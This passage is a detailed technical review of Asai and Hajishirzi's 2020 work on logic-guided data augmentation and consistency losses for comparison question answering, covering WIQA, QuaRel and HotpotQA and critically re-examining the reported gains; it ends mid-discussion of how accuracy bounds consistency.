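# Logic-guided data augmentation for consistent question answering (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020)

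## Comparison questions and the contradictory answers models gave

In question answering, a program reads a question, usually together with a passage of text, and returns an answer. A comparison question asks how two entities or events relate, such as which of two planets is larger or whether more rain means more erosion. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" creates a new question whose correct answer follows from the correct answer to the original, without any further knowledge of planets. Around 2020, the best models often answered one of two questions related in this way correctly and the other incorrectly.

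Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) tried to train models to stop giving contradictory answers. Their short paper, *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They proposed using logical rules to generate extra training questions automatically, and adding a consistency loss, a penalty that grows when a model's answers to related questions break a rule. Hannaneh Hajishirzi worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. UT Austin's profile of Akari Asai lists Hajishirzi as her doctoral adviser. Asai has since turned to retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before they answer.

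Two example questions in the paper illustrate how a model can contradict itself. The first is whether the sun would appear larger to someone on Earth or on Mercury, and the second is on which of the two it would appear smaller. The correct answers are Mercury for the first and Earth for the second. A model that answers "Mercury" to both has contradicted itself, and one can see this without knowing any astronomy.

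The other example involves three questions about a passage that describes rain seeping into wood and removing the finish as it evaporates. The first is how a tsunami would affect the wood's moisture, the second is how moister wood would affect weathering, and the third is how a tsunami would affect weathering. If a model answers "more" to the first two and "no effect" to the third, its three answers cannot all be true.

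Those examples illustrate the training questions, but Asai and Hajishirzi found contradictions of both kinds in the answers of RoBERTa, the pretrained language model they started from. One passage described B. Reeves Eason as a film director, actor and screenwriter, and Albert S. Rogell as a film director. RoBERTa picked Eason both when asked who had more scope of profession and when asked who had less.

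### The two rules

Write *q* for a question, *p* for the passage that comes with it and *a* for the answer a model predicts. Symmetric consistency means that when a question turns into its opposite, the answer turns into its opposite too:

$$(q, p, a) \rightarrow (q_{sym}, p, a_{sym})$$

Here $q_{sym}$ is the reversed question, with "larger" changed to "smaller", for example, and $a_{sym}$ is the opposite answer among the candidates. If the model answers the original question with *a*, it should answer the reversed one with $a_{sym}$.

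Transitive consistency concerns chains of cause and effect. Take two questions about the same passage, where the effect in $q_1$ is the cause in $q_2$. The wood example fits: $q_1$ runs from tsunami to moist wood, $q_2$ from moist wood to weathering. Join the ends and the result is a third question, $q_{trans}$, from tsunami to weathering. The answers to the two links should settle the answer to the whole:

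$$(q_1, p, a_1) \text{ and } (q_2, p, a_2) \text{ together imply } (q_{trans}, p, a_{trans})$$

Neither rule includes the correct answer, which Asai and Hajishirzi write as *a\**. The rules only constrain how a model's predictions relate to each other, so a model can satisfy both and still get every question wrong. For example, answering that the sun looks larger from Earth and smaller from Mercury satisfies the symmetry rule, but both answers are wrong.

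When a question has only two possible answers and reversing it reverses the correct one, a model that contradicts itself on the pair has made exactly one mistake. If a fifth of such pairs are contradictory, at least a tenth of the answers are wrong, and we can work this out without an answer key. Consistency therefore matters even to someone who only wants accuracy, but it is not a substitute for accuracy, because a model can remove a contradiction by changing the answer that was right.

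### Why an accurate model could contradict itself

In 2020 the usual way to build a question-answering system was to fine-tune a pretrained model. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) pretrained one such model, RoBERTa, on more than 160 gigabytes of English text. This pretraining hides some of the words in a passage and adjusts the model to predict them from the rest, which requires no human labels. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of questions with known answers, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to make the labelled answers more probable. The models were small by later standards. Asai and Hajishirzi's published code for one of their datasets loads the base size of RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters.

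Asai and Hajishirzi adapted the same model to three answer formats. When the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, the model reads the passage and question together and gives each category a probability. When each question has its own two choices, the model reads the passage and question once with each choice and scores both. When the answer is a piece of the passage, the model selects that piece.

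Ordinary fine-tuning scores each question separately. The loss goes down when the model answers "Mercury" to the question with "larger", and no term in the loss links this question to the one with "smaller". The model may learn to handle the pair if the training set also contains the reversed question with its own label, but usually it didn't. Asai and Hajishirzi report that two of their three datasets had no training pairs that required consistency.

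A model trained this way can also do well by taking shortcuts. One question in the paper asks which of two magazines, El Nuevo Cojo and Golf Magazine, is owned by Time Inc. The passage has the words "owned by Time Inc." right beside the name Golf Magazine, so a model can answer correctly by matching words. Adding "not" to the question doesn't change the passage, so a model that relies on matching will still answer Golf Magazine. The model may never have compared the two magazines, even though its mistake would look like a failure of logic.

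More labelled comparison questions would presumably help, but people had to write them. Asai and Hajishirzi point out that to write one, an annotator must either understand several paragraphs or tie the question carefully to a described situation. Most comparison datasets were therefore much smaller than the standard reading-comprehension ones. RACE, an exam-based dataset on which Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, has nearly 100,000 questions, while the smallest dataset in Asai and Hajishirzi's experiments has fewer than 3,000.

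### QuaRel and HotpotQA

The smallest dataset is QuaRel, which Tafjord, Clark and colleagues (2018) built to test qualitative reasoning, such as inferring that more friction means less speed. It has 2,771 short story questions with two choices each, split into 1,941 for training, 278 for development and 552 for testing. In a typical question, Alan's toy car travels further across bare wood than across thick carpet, and the reader must say whether the carpet or the floor has more resistance.

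Crowd workers wrote the questions. Each worker saw a relation in plain English, such as the one between friction and speed, thought of two objects or situations to compare, and wrote a story in their own words. Three more workers then answered follow-up questions about each story, and Tafjord and colleagues used the answers to work out its formal structure. Each training example took a lot of labor, but the resulting data was clean, and a person who answered the development questions got 96.4% right. Tafjord and colleagues also recognized that the task was hard for methods that rely on word association, because changing "more" to "less" can flip the answer while nearly every other word stays the same.

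HotpotQA is far larger, at 112,779 questions, but its collection procedure devoted only about a quarter of them to comparisons. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that a reader could answer only by combining two Wikipedia articles. In pilot studies, giving workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs didn't work, because most sets don't support a sensible question. For the comparison questions, the researchers made 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains, drew two entries from the same list and asked a worker to write a question comparing them. One of the resulting questions asks whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

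The answer to most of these is a span, a stretch of text copied from the passage, such as the name of one of the two players. Yang and colleagues had noticed the shortcut problem themselves. They considered "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" a bad question because the article on Iron Maiden alone gives the answer. They added yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country, to force a reader to use both articles. Asai and Hajishirzi trained on the whole mixture but evaluated only on comparison questions with span answers, so their scores exclude the yes/no questions.

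### WIQA, where the labels obey the rule by design

The third dataset, *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019), contains 40,695 "what if" questions about cause and effect, based on 379 paragraphs that describe processes such as beach erosion or evaporation. For example, would stormy weather lead to more erosion by the ocean, less erosion, or no change? The original labels are "correct", "opposite" and "no effect", which Asai and Hajishirzi call "more", "less" and "no effects". Their wording can mislead because some questions ask about a decrease. If the question is whether better-protected ears mean less sound, the right label is "more" because the effect happens as stated.

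Workers drew 2,107 influence graphs, and a program generated 40,000 questions from them, about 19 per graph. Each node is a change ("the wind is blowing harder"), and an arrow from one node to another has a plus sign if the first change promotes the second and a minus sign if it works against it. Each worker started with an empty graph with a fixed layout and filled it in by answering five questions. They completed a sentence of the form "if X occurs, it will have the intermediate effect Y", leading to a fixed outcome, then supplied opposites and outside causes.

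Any path through the graph yields a question about its two ends. The label is the product of the signs along the path, so two minus signs cancel. The instructions to workers give an example about rain. An Arctic chill makes the air less warm (minus), warmer air makes more water evaporate (plus), and more evaporation makes more rain (plus). The product is minus, so the answer to "does an Arctic chill result in more rain?" is "opposite", or "less".

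Transitivity therefore holds automatically in these labels. If you split a path at any point and multiply the signs in each part, the two products multiply to the label of the whole path. This doesn't apply to the "no effect" questions. Tandon and colleagues made those separately, by taking a change from one paragraph and asking about its effect in an unrelated one, so no path connects the two.

This makes WIQA an excellent dataset for testing a transitivity rule, but it also makes the rule look slightly more reliable than it is. Outside the dataset, the rule can fail. For example, exercise increases appetite, and appetite increases weight, but exercise may still reduce weight because it also affects weight in another way. WIQA's labels follow a single causal path and ignore any others. As a partial check, five workers answered each candidate test question from the paragraph, and Tandon and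 colleagues kept the 88% on which at least three agreed. They did not filter the training questions this way.

The signs also show when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. Asai and Hajishirzi print RoBERTa's answers to three questions about squirrels, for which the right label is always "more". RoBERTa answered "less" when asked whether heavy snow stops squirrels from eating as much as possible, "more" when asked whether being unable to eat stops them from gaining weight, and "less" when asked whether heavy snow stops them from gaining weight. The first and third answers are wrong, but the set is consistent because minus times plus is minus. A penalty for contradictions alone would therefore not have corrected either mistake.

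Other sets of answers were inconsistent too, which Tandon and colleagues, who built WIQA, had already seen in 2019 with earlier models. Their best model, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa's predecessor BERT, reached 73.8% accuracy, against 96.3% for humans. They then checked, graph by graph, how often a model's answers about two- and three-step paths agreed with its own answers about the single steps. They also checked pairs of effects known to be opposites, where a change that promotes one should work against the other. Random labels would pass this second check two times in nine. Tandon and colleagues concluded that the models were "far from consistent", and substantially less consistent than people, and suggested that reasoning with global consistency constraints might improve results.

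Something similar already existed for natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, had used logic rules during training to make NLI models less inconsistent. Swapping the two sentences of an NLI example produces a second, logically related example without any new writing. This doesn't work for a question about Mercury and the sun, because someone has to write the related question.

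## Making the extra questions and training on them

Asai and Hajishirzi had a program write the related questions using a short, human-made list of antonyms. To make the list, they took the 500 most frequent verbs, 50 verb phrases and the 500 most frequent adjectives from the training data of WIQA and QuaRel. Annotators kept the words that had some polarity, such as "increase" or "earlier", and wrote an antonym for each. This gave 64 pairs, including "stronger" and "weaker", "heat up" and "cool down", and "lose weight" and "gain weight". The program used the same pairs on HotpotQA, even though the annotators hadn't looked at its vocabulary.

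If a training question contains a word from the list, the program replaces it with its antonym. It can also add "not" to a question that fits a template such as "which ... is", or remove an existing "not". Swapping antonyms helped more than negation on WIQA and QuaRel, but on HotpotQA adding "not" helped about as much. This may be because some HotpotQA questions, such as the magazine question "which one is owned by Time Inc?", have no word with an obvious antonym.

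### Working out the new answers

The program assigns the right answer to each new question automatically. In QuaRel, where questions have two choices, it picks the one that wasn't the answer to the original question.

HotpotQA questions come without a list of choices, so the program searches each question for the titles of the accompanying paragraphs. If it finds two, and both belong to paragraphs that contain the evidence, it treats them as the candidate answers. The new answer is the candidate that was not the old answer.

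In a WIQA question, the program can reverse the cause, the effect or both. One reversal turns "more" into "less" and "less" into "more". Two reversals cancel out. The question about better-protected ears gives the following set:

| Cause | Effect asked about | What the program reversed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ears more protected | less sound | nothing | more |
| ears less protected | less sound | the cause | less |
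| ears more protected | more sound | the effect | less |
| ears less protected | more sound | both | more |

A label of "no effects" stays as it is, however many parts the program reverses.

To make transitive questions, the program finds two questions about the same passage where the effect in one is the cause in the other. It joins them only if the first link is labelled "more", and gives the new question the second link's label. The question about a tsunami's effect on weathering was made this way. Under WIQA's arithmetic of plus and minus signs, a first link labelled "less" would also determine the answer, since the program could reverse the second label. Asai and Hajishirzi left those chains out, so no generated question teaches the model that two "less" links combine to give "more".

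### Where the relabelling goes wrong

Reversing a cause doesn't always reverse its effect. Suppose a passage is about a farm, and the question is whether a lot more water would mean a larger harvest. The field would flood, so the label is "less". The program changes "more water" to "less water" and the label to "more", but a drought would also ruin the harvest, so the right label is still "less". Reversing both the cause and the effect fails too. The program would keep the label "less" for the question of whether a lot less water would mean a smaller harvest, when the right label is "more". The rule is safe only where the effect keeps moving in one direction as the cause grows, and harvests rise with water up to a point and then fall.

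The treatment of "no effects" has a similar flaw. Extra fertilizer does nothing for a field that already has enough, but removing fertilizer could hurt the crop. This probably does little harm on WIQA, because most changes labelled "no effects" come from an unrelated paragraph, and the opposite of an irrelevant change is usually irrelevant too. The "more" and "less" labels come from graphs in which workers supplied the opposites themselves, so WIQA is largely built on the same assumption as the program. A good score on WIQA therefore can't show whether the assumption is true of farms.

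Swapping in antonyms can produce wrong labels in HotpotQA for a different reason. For example, a question might ask which of two bands has more than five members, when one has six and the other has five. If "more" is changed to "less", neither band fits, but the program will still name the five-member band. Asai and Hajishirzi don't report checking by hand how many generated labels were wrong.

### How many questions they added

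Adding every question the program can generate might make the training data too unlike the original data, so Asai and Hajishirzi added only a random sample. For WIQA they kept 50% of the generated questions, which added 24,715 examples to the original 30,000 or so. For QuaRel they kept 80%, or 836 examples, which made the training set 43% larger. For HotpotQA they kept 90%, or 3,538 examples, which is only about 4% of the training set of about 90,000 questions.

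Nearly all the examples that the program could add to WIQA were symmetric. WIQA's original training data already contained 3,238 symmetric and 4,287 transitive examples. Asai and Hajishirzi counted 50,732 symmetric pairs and 1,609 transitive triples that were missing from it.

Asai and Hajishirzi drew the sample once, before training, and used it throughout. They found that this did as well as other sampling strategies or better, and it is simpler than choosing the examples on which the model currently contradicts itself.

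### Turning a logical rule into a penalty

Minervini and Riedel (2018) had searched for contradictions in this way in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, which lists five rules for NLI. Every sentence entails itself. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Entailment is transitive, so if "the girl plays with a red ball" entails "the girl plays with a ball", and that entails "the girl plays", then the first sentence entails the last. Under the other two rules, if one sentence entails another or is neutral to it, the second can't contradict the first.

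A rule of the form "if *body*, then *head*" is easy to check on a model's final answers, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Minervini and Riedel therefore used the model's probabilities:

$$\max(0,\; p(\text{body}) - p(\text{head}))$$

The penalty is zero as long as the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. For rules with two premises joined by "and", Asai and Hajishirzi needed a t-norm, a function that replaces the logical "and" with arithmetic on probabilities. They chose the Gödel t-norm, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities.

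During training, a program edited sentences by changing a word or by cutting or inserting a phrase, and searched for the edits that made the penalty largest. A language model screened out implausible sentences, and the NLI model learned to reduce the penalty on the rest. Minervini and Riedel reported far fewer violations, and relative accuracy gains of up to 79.6% on test sets designed to make models fail. Accuracy on the two standard NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, didn't reliably improve.

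Li and colleagues dropped the search for hard examples and mostly used the product t-norm, which multiplies the probabilities instead. Write *a* and *b* for the probabilities that a model gives to statements *A* and *B*. Under the product t-norm, "*A* and *B*" becomes $ab$, and "if *A* then *B*" becomes $\min(1, b/a)$, which equals 1 whenever *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Symmetry needs the implication to hold in both directions, so "*A* if and only if *B*" becomes

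$$\min\left(1, \frac{b}{a}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

One of these factors is always 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Training minimizes a loss, so take the negative logarithm:

$$-\log \frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)} = |\log a - \log b|$$

The loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The same method turns the label "The right answer is *Y*" into the negative logarithm of the probability of *Y*, which is cross-entropy, the loss that people already used for fine-tuning. The losses for labels and logical rules are therefore in the same units, so it makes sense to add them.

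The loss terms for the rules don't need labels, so Li and colleagues could train BERT on 100,000 pairs and 100,000 triples of image captions drawn at random from the same collection, as well as on labelled pairs with the two sentences swapped. They used the symmetry of contradiction and four transitivity rules (for instance, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z). Without these loss terms, when BERT classified a pair of sentences as a contradiction in one order, it predicted a different label in the other order about 60% of the time. With them, this fell to 25.5%. Among cases where a transitivity rule applied, violations fell from 15.2% to 4.2%. Accuracy changed little, from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI and from 84.0% to 84.2% on MultiNLI.

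Some of that consistency came from the model predicting neutral more often. In one run, the number of caption pairs that BERT labeled neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425 out of 100,000. Li and colleagues expected a rise, since two random captions seldom entail or contradict each other. But the violation rate for the rule about P, H and Z dropped only from 49.6% to 46.5%, and most of the improvement in transitivity came from rules with a neutral premise.

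### The loss that Asai and Hajishirzi used

In place of swapped sentences, Asai and Hajishirzi had their generated questions, so they could take over the symmetry loss almost unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sym} = |\log p(a \mid q, p) - \log p(a_{aug} \mid q_{aug}, p)|$$

Here $a$ is the labelled answer to the original question, and $a_{aug}$ is the answer that the program attached to the generated one. For a chain, they multiplied the probabilities of the two links, which in logarithms means adding:

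$$\mathcal{L}_{trans} = |\log p(a_1 \mid q_1, p) + \log p(a_2 \mid q_2, p) - \log p(a_{trans} \mid q_{trans}, p)|$$

The full objective adds both to the ordinary task loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda_{sym}\mathcal{L}_{sym} + \lambda_{trans}\mathcal{L}_{trans}$$

The two λs are weights set by hand. A question without a partner contributes nothing to the consistency terms.

| | WIQA | QuaRel | HotpotQA |
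|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the symmetry loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the transitivity loss | 0.05 | not used | not used |
| Epochs before the consistency loss starts | 3 | 25 | 3 |
| Maximum epochs in total | 15 | 150 | 6 |

Asai and Hajishirzi delayed the consistency loss because a model's early answers are poor, and there is little point in making poor answers agree. They call the delay annealing, though the weights jump straight from zero to their full values. For HotpotQA, they also left out the generated questions for the first three epochs, or passes through the training data. Training stopped early if the development score had not improved for 5 epochs on WIQA or 10 on QuaRel.

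The command for training the WIQA model in Asai and Hajishirzi's published code sets the second weight, presumably the one for transitivity, to 0.1, twice the value in the paper. They also warn there that models are sensitive to hyperparameters on WIQA and that changing the batch size may change the results. They tuned the settings for the RoBERTa baseline and kept them for their own method, so if the tuning favored either model, it favored the baseline.

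### The loss on real predictions

The question about protected ears illustrates the symmetry loss. The correct answer is "more" for the original question and "less" when the cause is reversed.

Plain RoBERTa gave "more" a probability of 0.79 on the original question and 0.87 on the reversed one. That left at most 0.13 for "less", the right answer to the reversed question, so the consistency loss would be at least |log 0.79 − log 0.13|, or 1.80 (with natural logarithms). Training on the generated questions without the consistency loss raised the probability of "more" on the original question to 0.93. The model still gave "more" 0.72 on the reversed question, which left at most 0.28 for "less" and a loss of at least 1.20. With the consistency loss added, the model gave 0.93 to "more" on the original question and 0.89 to "less" on the reversed one, for a loss of 0.04.

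It is one example, and Asai and Hajishirzi picked it to illustrate their method. Their chain about snow and squirrels is weaker evidence for the transitivity loss. After training on generated questions alone, the model gave the right answers probabilities of 0.48, 0.94 and 0.43. It was unsure about two of the three, but the product of the first two is 0.45, close to the third, so the loss was already only 0.05. The model trained with the consistency loss gave 0.94, 0.93 and 0.87. That is much better, but a loss of 0.05 with a weight of 0.05 can't directly account for much of the improvement. The symmetry loss may have helped, or the second training run may have gone differently by chance.

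### Two equally wrong answers cost nothing

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 on both a question and its reversal. The symmetry loss is zero because the probabilities match, even though the model is badly wrong on both. Only the task loss, about 6 for the pair, pushes the model to change. Li and colleagues ran into an extreme version of this problem. With no labels at all, their losses could push every prediction to "neutral", which is useless but breaks none of their rules.

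Asai and Hajishirzi had a label for every question, original or generated, and this protects them. It also makes their symmetry loss a more modest thing than the logic suggests. The negative logarithm of the right answer's probability is the ordinary task loss for a question, so $\mathcal{L}_{sym}$ is just the gap between the task losses of the two questions. Count each question once in the task loss, add half the gap, as on WIQA, and the total works out to

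$$0.5 \times (\text{smaller task loss}) + 1.5 \times (\text{larger task loss})$$

The loss therefore counts whichever question of the pair the model answers worse three times as much as the other. On QuaRel, where the weight is 0.1, the two factors are 0.9 and 1.1. As long as the weight is below 1, both factors are positive, so the total loss falls whenever either right answer becomes more probable. This is a sensible way to use a pair of labelled questions, but the term adds no information about the right answers beyond what the labels supply.

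### A chain can be penalized for being right

The transitivity rule runs in one direction. If both links hold, the conclusion holds, but the conclusion may also be true for some other reason, and a model may have good grounds to be surer of it than of the links. Li and colleagues built this into their loss with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(\log a_1 + \log a_2 - \log a_3)$$

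Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the probabilities of the two links, and $a_3$ is the probability of the conclusion. Asai and Hajishirzi used an absolute value instead, which treats the rule as an "if and only if".

If the two links have probabilities of 0.9 each and the conclusion has 0.95, the rule is satisfied because the conclusion is more probable than the product of the links, 0.81. Li and colleagues' loss is then 0. Asai and Hajishirzi's is |log 0.81 − log 0.95|, or about 0.16, and the model can reduce it by becoming less confident in a correct conclusion.

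The absolute value does little harm when all three questions have labels. At a weight of 0.05, it weakens the pull toward the right conclusion by only 5% and strengthens the pull on each link by the same amount. On unlabelled chains, such as the caption triples that Li and colleagues used, there would be no task loss to counteract this effect, so the one-sided version would be the better choice.

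## Checking whether the method worked

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) added their generated questions to RoBERTa's training data, which made its answers more accurate and less contradictory on all three datasets. Adding the consistency loss as well improved results slightly on WIQA and QuaRel but worsened them slightly on HotpotQA.

| 2020 results (%) | RoBERTa | With generated questions | With generated questions and consistency loss |
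|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA, accuracy | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| WIQA, violation rate | 12.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| QuaRel, accuracy | 80.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| QuaRel, violation rate | 19.2 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| HotpotQA, violation rate | 65.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The accuracy scores come from the test sets. The HotpotQA score is F1 on the development set. F1 gives partial credit when the predicted span shares words with the right one. The violation rate, which follows Minervini and Riedel, is how often a rule's conclusion failed in the cases where its premise held in a model's predictions.

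On WIQA, the full method cut violations of symmetry from 13.9% to 8.3% and violations of transitivity from 10.0% to 2.5%. Transitivity improved more, which is a little surprising because very few of the generated questions were transitive. Perhaps the model got better at the individual links, which made its answers about chains of links more consistent.

### Where the headline gains came from

In their abstract, Asai and Hajishirzi report gains of 1–5% over RoBERTa and 5–8% over the best earlier systems, and a 58% reduction in violations on HotpotQA. All of these figures need some explanation.

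The best earlier score on WIQA was 73.8%, from BERT. Plain RoBERTa reached 77.5%, and adding the method raised that to 78.5%, so 3.7 of the 4.7 points gained came from using a newer pretrained model and only 1.0 came from the method. The method helped more on QuaRel, where the earlier best was 76.6%. RoBERTa alone added 3.4 points and the method added another 5.0, for a score of 85.0%.

The reported 58% reduction in violations is a drop of 58 percentage points, from 65.2% to 7.2%. The relative reduction is 89%, so Asai and Hajishirzi understated their result. A reader who took 58% as the relative reduction would expect about 27% of the pairs to remain contradictory.

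However, the consistency loss did not contribute to the drop in violations. The generated questions alone reduced violations to 6.3%, and adding the loss raised them to 7.2% and lowered F1 by 1.1 points. Asai and Hajishirzi report a gain of 2.5 points on HotpotQA, but that also came from the generated questions alone, and the full method gained 1.4 points.

Asai and Hajishirzi don't explain why the loss hurt. Mislabelled questions may be one reason. A model that correctly rejects a wrong label appears to answer that question badly. The loss gives extra weight to the worse-answered question of a pair, so it pushes the model harder toward the wrong label. The drop could also be chance, but the loss lowered the score by a similar 1.2 points when they trained on a fifth of the data.

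Even where the loss helped, it raised accuracy only slightly, by 0.2 points on WIQA (about 8 of 3,993 test questions) and 0.3 points on QuaRel (fewer than 2 of 552). Its best result is the drop in QuaRel's violation rate from 13.3% to 10.3%.

### Training on a fifth of the data

Asai and Hajishirzi also trained on smaller samples of the labelled questions. They write that their method, trained with 20% of the labels, performs about as well as a baseline trained on all of them.

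| Development score (%) | RoBERTa | With generated questions | With generated questions and consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA, 20% of the data | 61.1 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| WIQA, 40% | 74.1 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| WIQA, 100% | 74.9 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| QuaRel, 20% | 56.4 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| QuaRel, 100% | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA, 20% | 71.0 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| HotpotQA, 100% | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |

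On WIQA, the full method trained on a fifth of the data nearly matched RoBERTa trained on all of it, with 73.9% accuracy against 74.9%. In the same comparison on QuaRel, it was well behind, at 70.9% against 81.1%. On HotpotQA, even the better version of the method, which omits the consistency loss, fell 2.4 points short.

The 12.8-point gain on WIQA with 20% of the training data looks odd beside the gain of only 2.0 points with 40%. Plain RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 74.1% when the data doubled from 20% to 40%, then by less than a point when the remaining 60% was added. Tandon and colleagues got 62.4% on the test set from a BERT model that never saw the passage. So RoBERTa may have learned very little about using the passage in the 20% run, either because 6,000 questions were too few or because that run went badly. Repeating it with a different random seed would have been an easy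 way to find out.

When trained on a fifth of QuaRel, which is fewer than 400 questions, plain RoBERTa did only slightly better than chance. The method raised accuracy by 14.5 points. That is a large and useful gain for someone with very few labels, though it doesn't make up for leaving out the other 1,500 questions.

### Paraphrases did much of the work on QuaRel

Extra training questions might have helped even if they weren't made using logic. To check this, Asai and Hajishirzi made a different set of extra questions by replacing verbs and adjectives using WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Paraphrasing a question this way doesn't change its answer.

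| Development results (%) | WIQA accuracy | WIQA violations | QuaRel accuracy | QuaRel violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.9 | 12.0 | 81.1 | 19.2 |
| Paraphrased questions | 75.2 | 12.3 | 83.3 | 14.5 |
| Logic-guided questions | 76.3 | 6.0 | 84.5 | 13.5 |
| Consistency loss only | 75.8 | 11.4 | – | – |
| Logic-guided questions and loss | 77.0 | 5.8 | 85.1 | 10.3 |

Asai and Hajishirzi conclude that paraphrasing did not notably improve accuracy or consistency. This is right for WIQA, where paraphrases left the violation rate unchanged while the logic-guided questions halved it. That difference is the clearest evidence in the paper that the rules themselves matter.

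On QuaRel, paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 3.4 for the logic-guided questions. It also cut violations by 4.7 points, compared with 5.7. (In the main results, the violation rate with logic-guided questions is 13.3% instead of 13.5%, a negligible difference.) The 1.2-point accuracy advantage of the logic-guided questions is about 3 questions in a development set of 278. With so few training questions, the model probably benefited from almost any additional practice with comparative words.

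Asai and Hajishirzi didn't run the paraphrase test on HotpotQA, where violations fell the most. I would be surprised if a model could learn what "not" does from synonyms.

Using the loss without any generated questions was possible only on WIQA, which already contained some related questions. This raised accuracy by 0.9 points and barely changed the violation rate.

### How much of this could be chance

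Asai and Hajishirzi report no repeated runs or error bars. The example commands in their published code all use the same random seed, 789. They mention high variance early in training on WIQA and QuaRel, and their code comes with a warning about sensitivity to hyperparameters, so results from several runs would be useful.

One of the QuaRel scores, 81.1%, doesn't match any whole number of right answers out of 278, since 225 is 80.9% and 226 is 81.3%. Asai and Hajishirzi may have averaged several runs or dropped a few questions, but they mention neither.

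The size of the test sets also limits the evidence. If the two QuaRel scores came from separate samples of 552 questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.3 points, a bit less than half the 5.0-point gain. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise, so the gain is probably real.

The gain on WIQA is less certain. It is 1.0 point, or 40 of 3,993 questions, and the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The questions also come from only 41 paragraphs on 12 topics, almost 100 questions per paragraph. One error in processing a paragraph can lead a model to answer many of its questions incorrectly, so the true uncertainty is larger than this. The development set, which covers different topics, supports the method with a gain of 2.1 points, although Asai and Hajishirzi also used that set to decide when to stop training.

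### Other scores on WIQA

Asai and Hajishirzi's RoBERTa baseline scored 77.5% on the WIQA test set. *Relational Gating for "What If" Reasoning* (Zheng and Kordjamshidi, 2021) lists a RoBERTa baseline at 74.77% on the same test set. The 2.7-point gap between the baselines is almost three times what the method added. Against the weaker baseline, the method would have seemed to add 3.7 points. Asai and Hajishirzi deserve credit for tuning their baseline carefully, but on this dataset tuning seems to matter more than logic-guided augmentation.

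Zheng and Kordjamshidi's own model reached 80.18%, against 78.5% for Asai and Hajishirzi's. Their model builds on RoBERTa-base, scores every word in the question and passage, and keeps the ten highest-scoring words from each. It then picks the ten most important pairs among those words, which are meant to trace the chain of cause and effect. When they added Asai and Hajishirzi's extra questions and consistency loss, accuracy on the development set rose by only about 0.1 to 0.15 points. They don't report violation rates, so the answers may still have become more consistent.

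They also break the scores down by question type. RoBERTa got 89.5% of the "no effect" questions right, but only 61.3% of the questions about changes that the paragraph doesn't mention. The "no effect" questions make up 37% of the test set, and reversing them doesn't change the answer. Asai and Hajishirzi give no such breakdown, so it's unclear whether their gain came from the questions that the symmetry rule mainly concerns.

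The large version of Zheng and Kordjamshidi's model got the best score in their comparison, 82.46%, on a second test set of 3,003 questions.

More recent scores are much lower, and they come from a different test. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, gave 212 WIQA questions to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They reworded the questions to reduce ambiguity and left out the "no effect" ones, which are the easiest for fine-tuned models. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 53% with various prompting methods. After they fine-tuned the models on a separate set of causal reasoning problems, the highest accuracy was 56%. None of this fine-tuning used WIQA's own training questions, so the scores can't be meaningfully compared with 78.5%. The models were also small by 2025 standards.

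### The same program probably wrote the test

QuaRel and HotpotQA had no reversed pairs in their training data, so Asai and Hajishirzi almost certainly used their program to generate the ones they tested on. They don't describe this step, but their WIQA code has an option to run the program on the development and test questions too.

If so, the reversed test questions used the same 64 antonym pairs and the same templates for "not" as the training questions. A model trained on "which one is not owned by" was then tested on more questions of that form. The fall from 65.2% to 6.3% shows that RoBERTa learned this pattern and could apply it to new passages. It doesn't show that the model could handle a reversal worded differently, such as asking which magazine has a different owner from Time.

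The program's mistakes would also affect the measure of consistency. If reversing a question doesn't reverse its answer, as with the flooded farm, a model that wrongly flips its answer counts as consistent. WIQA may be less affected, because it has its own related questions and the code has an evaluation mode that adds only questions from the original data.

### How accuracy limits consistency

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer chances to contradict itself, which means any method that raised accuracy would produce some of the fall in violations. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how accuracy and consistency are related. They count a pair of questions as consistent only if a model gets both right, which is stricter than the symmetry rule.

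If a model correctly answers $a$ of the $2n$ questions in $n$ pairs, it can get both questions right in at most $a/2$ pairs. Its $2n - a$ wrong answers can affect at most $2n - a$ pairs, so when $a > n$, it must get both questions right in at least $a - n$ pairs. With 100 pairs and 150 right answers, for example, it must get both questions right in 50 to 75 pairs.

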